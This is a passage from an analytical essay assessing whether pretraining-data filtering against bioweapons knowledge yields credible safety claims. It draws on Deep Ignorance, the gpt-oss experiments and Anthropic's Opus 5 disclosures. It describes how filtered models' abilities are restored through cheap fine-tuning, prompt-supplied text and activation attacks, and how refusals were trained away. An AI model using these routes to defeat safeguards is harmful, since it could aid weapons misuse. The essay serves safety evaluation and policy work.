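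Even a broad set of short tests can rank models wrongly. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours to design 30 proteins that bind to a muscle-regulating protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs and another delivered none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence, but Anthropic used them to help argue that Opus 5 was less able to help with novel weapons.

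A test could also underestimate a filtered model. The model might do badly on a virology quiz but still be useful in a long project, where it can look up facts and mostly needs to plan, analyse data and notice errors. No one appears to have compared a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one on such tasks. Of the six premises, this one probably has the least evidence.

### How hard the testers tried

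A model can score badly because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because it refuses to answer. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the version of gpt-oss prepared for release scored zero because it refused. After Wallace and colleagues trained it further, it scored above the human experts. Its score rose partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become better at biology.

OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss extra training to simulate a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers, and let the model browse the web during training. Few outside groups could make a comparable effort, so the results are strong evidence about what gpt-oss could do at the time. They are weaker evidence about what it had learned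 in pretraining, because the extra training included biology datasets and may have taught it new material. This hardly matters for a safety claim, since an attacker could teach the model too, but it makes a counterfactual claim harder to support because the effect of the original data is harder to isolate.

*Deep Ignorance* tested its filtered models against several kinds of attack besides fine-tuning. One attack, which directly altered the models' internal activations, was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models better tricks for multiple-choice tests. They also acknowledge that their attacks can give only a lower bound on the worst case.

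Several researchers regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Such evidence would be useful in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. But simply rescaling the weights reversed which of two *Deep Ignorance* models relearned faster, so slow relearning shouldn't count for much by itself.

### What users can add later

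If a model's weights are public, the premise that nothing will restore the filtered-out ability is usually false. Filtered models can use hazardous text placed in the prompt, and further training on suitable text, using less than $100 of computing, restores much or all of the lost ability. The safety claim must then rest on the weaker premise that dangerous users won't have the right text or the skill to use it.

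The developer also can't withdraw a model once others have copied it, so a safety claim made at release has to hold even if people later have better search tools and larger specialist datasets. Maiwald and colleagues conclude from their protein models that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

With hosted access, users send requests to a model on the company's servers. The company can refuse to fine-tune it on hazardous text, block some searches, monitor conversations and suspend accounts. The safety claim then covers these controls as well as the model. For Opus 5, Anthropic relies on classifiers that screen conversations in real time, limits on who can be exempted from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the weights. It describes the remaining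 risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible.

Filtering is still useful in a hosted system because screening is unlikely to stop every attack, and a filtered model can reveal less when one succeeds. It also helps if someone steals the weights, because the company's other controls then no longer apply, as with an open model. A filtered model can therefore support a stronger safety claim when it is hosted than when its weights are public, if the hosted system's other protections work.

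### From smaller models to the largest ones

The largest models in the matched experiments on hazardous text have 6.9 billion parameters. The closest thing to evidence from a much larger training run comes from OpenAI.

When training gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which scored similarly on general tests but was trained without that reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing and found that o4-mini did no better on biology, though they had expected it to. They concluded that reducing the biology data had no substantial effect.

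This comparison was a poor test of filtering, though its result is sometimes treated as evidence that filtering fails at scale. The two models differed in more than their training data, and those other differences could have hidden an effect. OpenAI had also only halved the biology data. A model would need to be only $2^{1/1.15} \approx 1.8$ times larger to learn a fact that had become half as common, according to the power law that Gu and colleagues measured. Wallace and colleagues mention no difference in data besides the halving, so o4-mini may have had the same weapons filter as gpt-oss.

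They suggest that the result may also be good news, because attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. This is reasonable for the kind of biology that OpenAI reduced in the training data. But attackers might still gain by training the model on text that the weapons filter removed, which it may never have seen.

An unfiltered twin of the larger gpt-oss model would have cost about $8.4 million to train. That estimate combines the 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors given in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card with the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The smaller gpt-oss model took a little over a tenth as much computing, so its twin would have cost roughly $1 million. Comparing the smaller model with its twin would have been much more informative than the comparison with o4-mini.

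### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has described its filtering in a few sentences. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says the company used its content-moderation system and safety classifiers to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or information hazards, including weapons-related material. The gpt-oss model card adds that the filtering focused on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The most specific public detail about how much the company removed is that filtering halved some biology datasets.

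Google describes its filtering even more generally. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for Google's open models, to make them less likely to produce harmful content. The harms it lists include hate speech, sexual material, private information and dangerous instructions. Most of these concern a model's tendency to produce certain content, whereas a weapons filter is meant to limit its knowledge. NVIDIA, which hosts the later Gemma 4, describes that model's filtering as covering child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety.

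Maiwald and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 3 as a widely used model with filtered pretraining data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements about filtering from companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none of the companies explained precisely what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had judged the filter's success.

This hasn't changed much in more recent documents. Anthropic's description of Opus 5's training data, published in July 2026, mentions "deduplication and classification" but doesn't explain what the classifiers looked for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another language model, says its developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. They leave detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

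Anthropic doesn't claim that Opus 5 lacks dangerous knowledge. The model scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.22, and the company treats it as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Without an unfiltered twin for comparison, nobody outside the company can tell whether or by how much filtering lowered that score. For Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. This claim is also about the safeguards, not about what the model knows.

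Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies could easily afford this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" about it. She attributed the secrecy to competition and copyright worries. A company that also fears helping attackers by describing its filter's gaps could still publish the number of documents removed, an estimate of the number missed and the scores of a matched pair of models without revealing the filter's terms.

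### Whether a filter can be precise enough

Even a low rate of false alarms can cause a lot of damage when hazardous documents are rare. In the example with a billion documents, suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then removes about 10 million harmless documents along with the 99,000 hazardous ones, a ratio of roughly 100 to one. That is only 1% of the dataset, but the false alarms would mostly be in subjects close to the hazardous one. If the dataset had 30 million biology documents and all the false alarms were among them, a third of the biology would be lost.

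An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has said publicly that this kind of trade-off led the company not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect, and broader filters gave mixed results. Better results would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry text that the models would have become much less useful for science. The employee also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with tools.

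A researcher who worked on *Deep Ignorance* replied that this was useful to know but hard to interpret, because Anthropic hadn't explained how sophisticated its filter was or how much related knowledge the models lost. It also hadn't said whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, whether its tests resembled exams or real projects, or whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The researcher cited *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that even a simple filter can preserve a model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

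The researcher also suggested a way to avoid the trade-off. A company could release a model trained on filtered data to most users, then train a copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered scientists. Few people need advanced virology from a chatbot, so most users would hardly notice the difference. The modules that Roland and colleagues developed would serve the same purpose.

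A more basic objection is that even a perfect filter would leave the knowledge available on the web. To stop a capable model from finding and using it there, a company would need to monitor the model's use or train it to refuse, and if those protections worked well, filtering might seem unnecessary. This objection is weak for open models, because users can remove the protections. It is stronger for hosted models, but it still assumes that the protections rarely fail.

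The two sides are partly describing different goals. The *Deep Ignorance* filter made a small model worse at answering questions from memory. Anthropic wanted to bring a far more capable model below a danger threshold even when it could use tools. A filter could easily be precise enough for the first goal but not the second. The public evidence favours the more pessimistic view of the second goal, but only weakly, because it is mostly Anthropic's brief account and OpenAI's imperfect comparison.

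### How strong a claim the evidence can support

The weakest useful claim is that a filtered model scores lower on a particular test than it would have without the filter. One matched pair of models can support this claim, preferably with several training runs. *Deep Ignorance* and the protein experiments already support it for their own tests, but a lower score doesn't establish that anyone is safer.

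A developer could also claim that filtering makes misuse more expensive, because an attacker would have to find suitable text, get expert help and retrain the model. Researchers have measured only the computing cost well, and it is small. O'Brien and colleagues think that assembling good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, but this is a guess based on what it cost to create WMDP. The claim is therefore weak for an attacker who already has the papers. With hosted access, an attacker has to get past the company's safeguards, and filtering may not make that any harder.

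For many developers, the most important claim is that the model gives novices no meaningful help. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk is meaningful help that lets novices create known threats, beyond what they could have managed otherwise. Anthropic uses a similar threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds.

To test this claim directly, researchers would give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how many complete a harmless stand-in task. Even a large trial would leave considerable uncertainty. With 200 people in each group and a 10% success rate in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±6 percentage points, so the model might still have raised the success rate from 10% to nearly 16%. To show that the filter was responsible for the result, the researchers would also need a third group using the unfiltered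 twin. Anthropic didn't run any trials with human participants for Opus 5 because it judged that the model didn't go beyond Mythos 5.

Developers sometimes support this claim by comparing a model with a stronger one. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, thorough testing of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. OpenAI made a similar argument for gpt-oss. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse on most of the internal biology tests than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do. Neither argument depends on whether the filter worked. The comparison with other open models is also risky as a general rule, because each release could be only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total risk keeps rising.

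Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, commit to safety measures that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, taking into account how they release the model. The code lists filtering training data as one possible measure. Signatories also commit to testing that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's abilities. A developer of an open model would therefore need to test whether the filter's effect survives fine-tuning, and reporting the percentage of documents removed would not be enough.

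The strongest claim is that the model has no dangerous capability. No finite set of tests can establish this, and filtering can't either unless the developer knows that the remaining data contains neither the hazardous facts nor the means to work them out. Even then, the claim would cover the model only until someone gave it a document, a search tool or more training.
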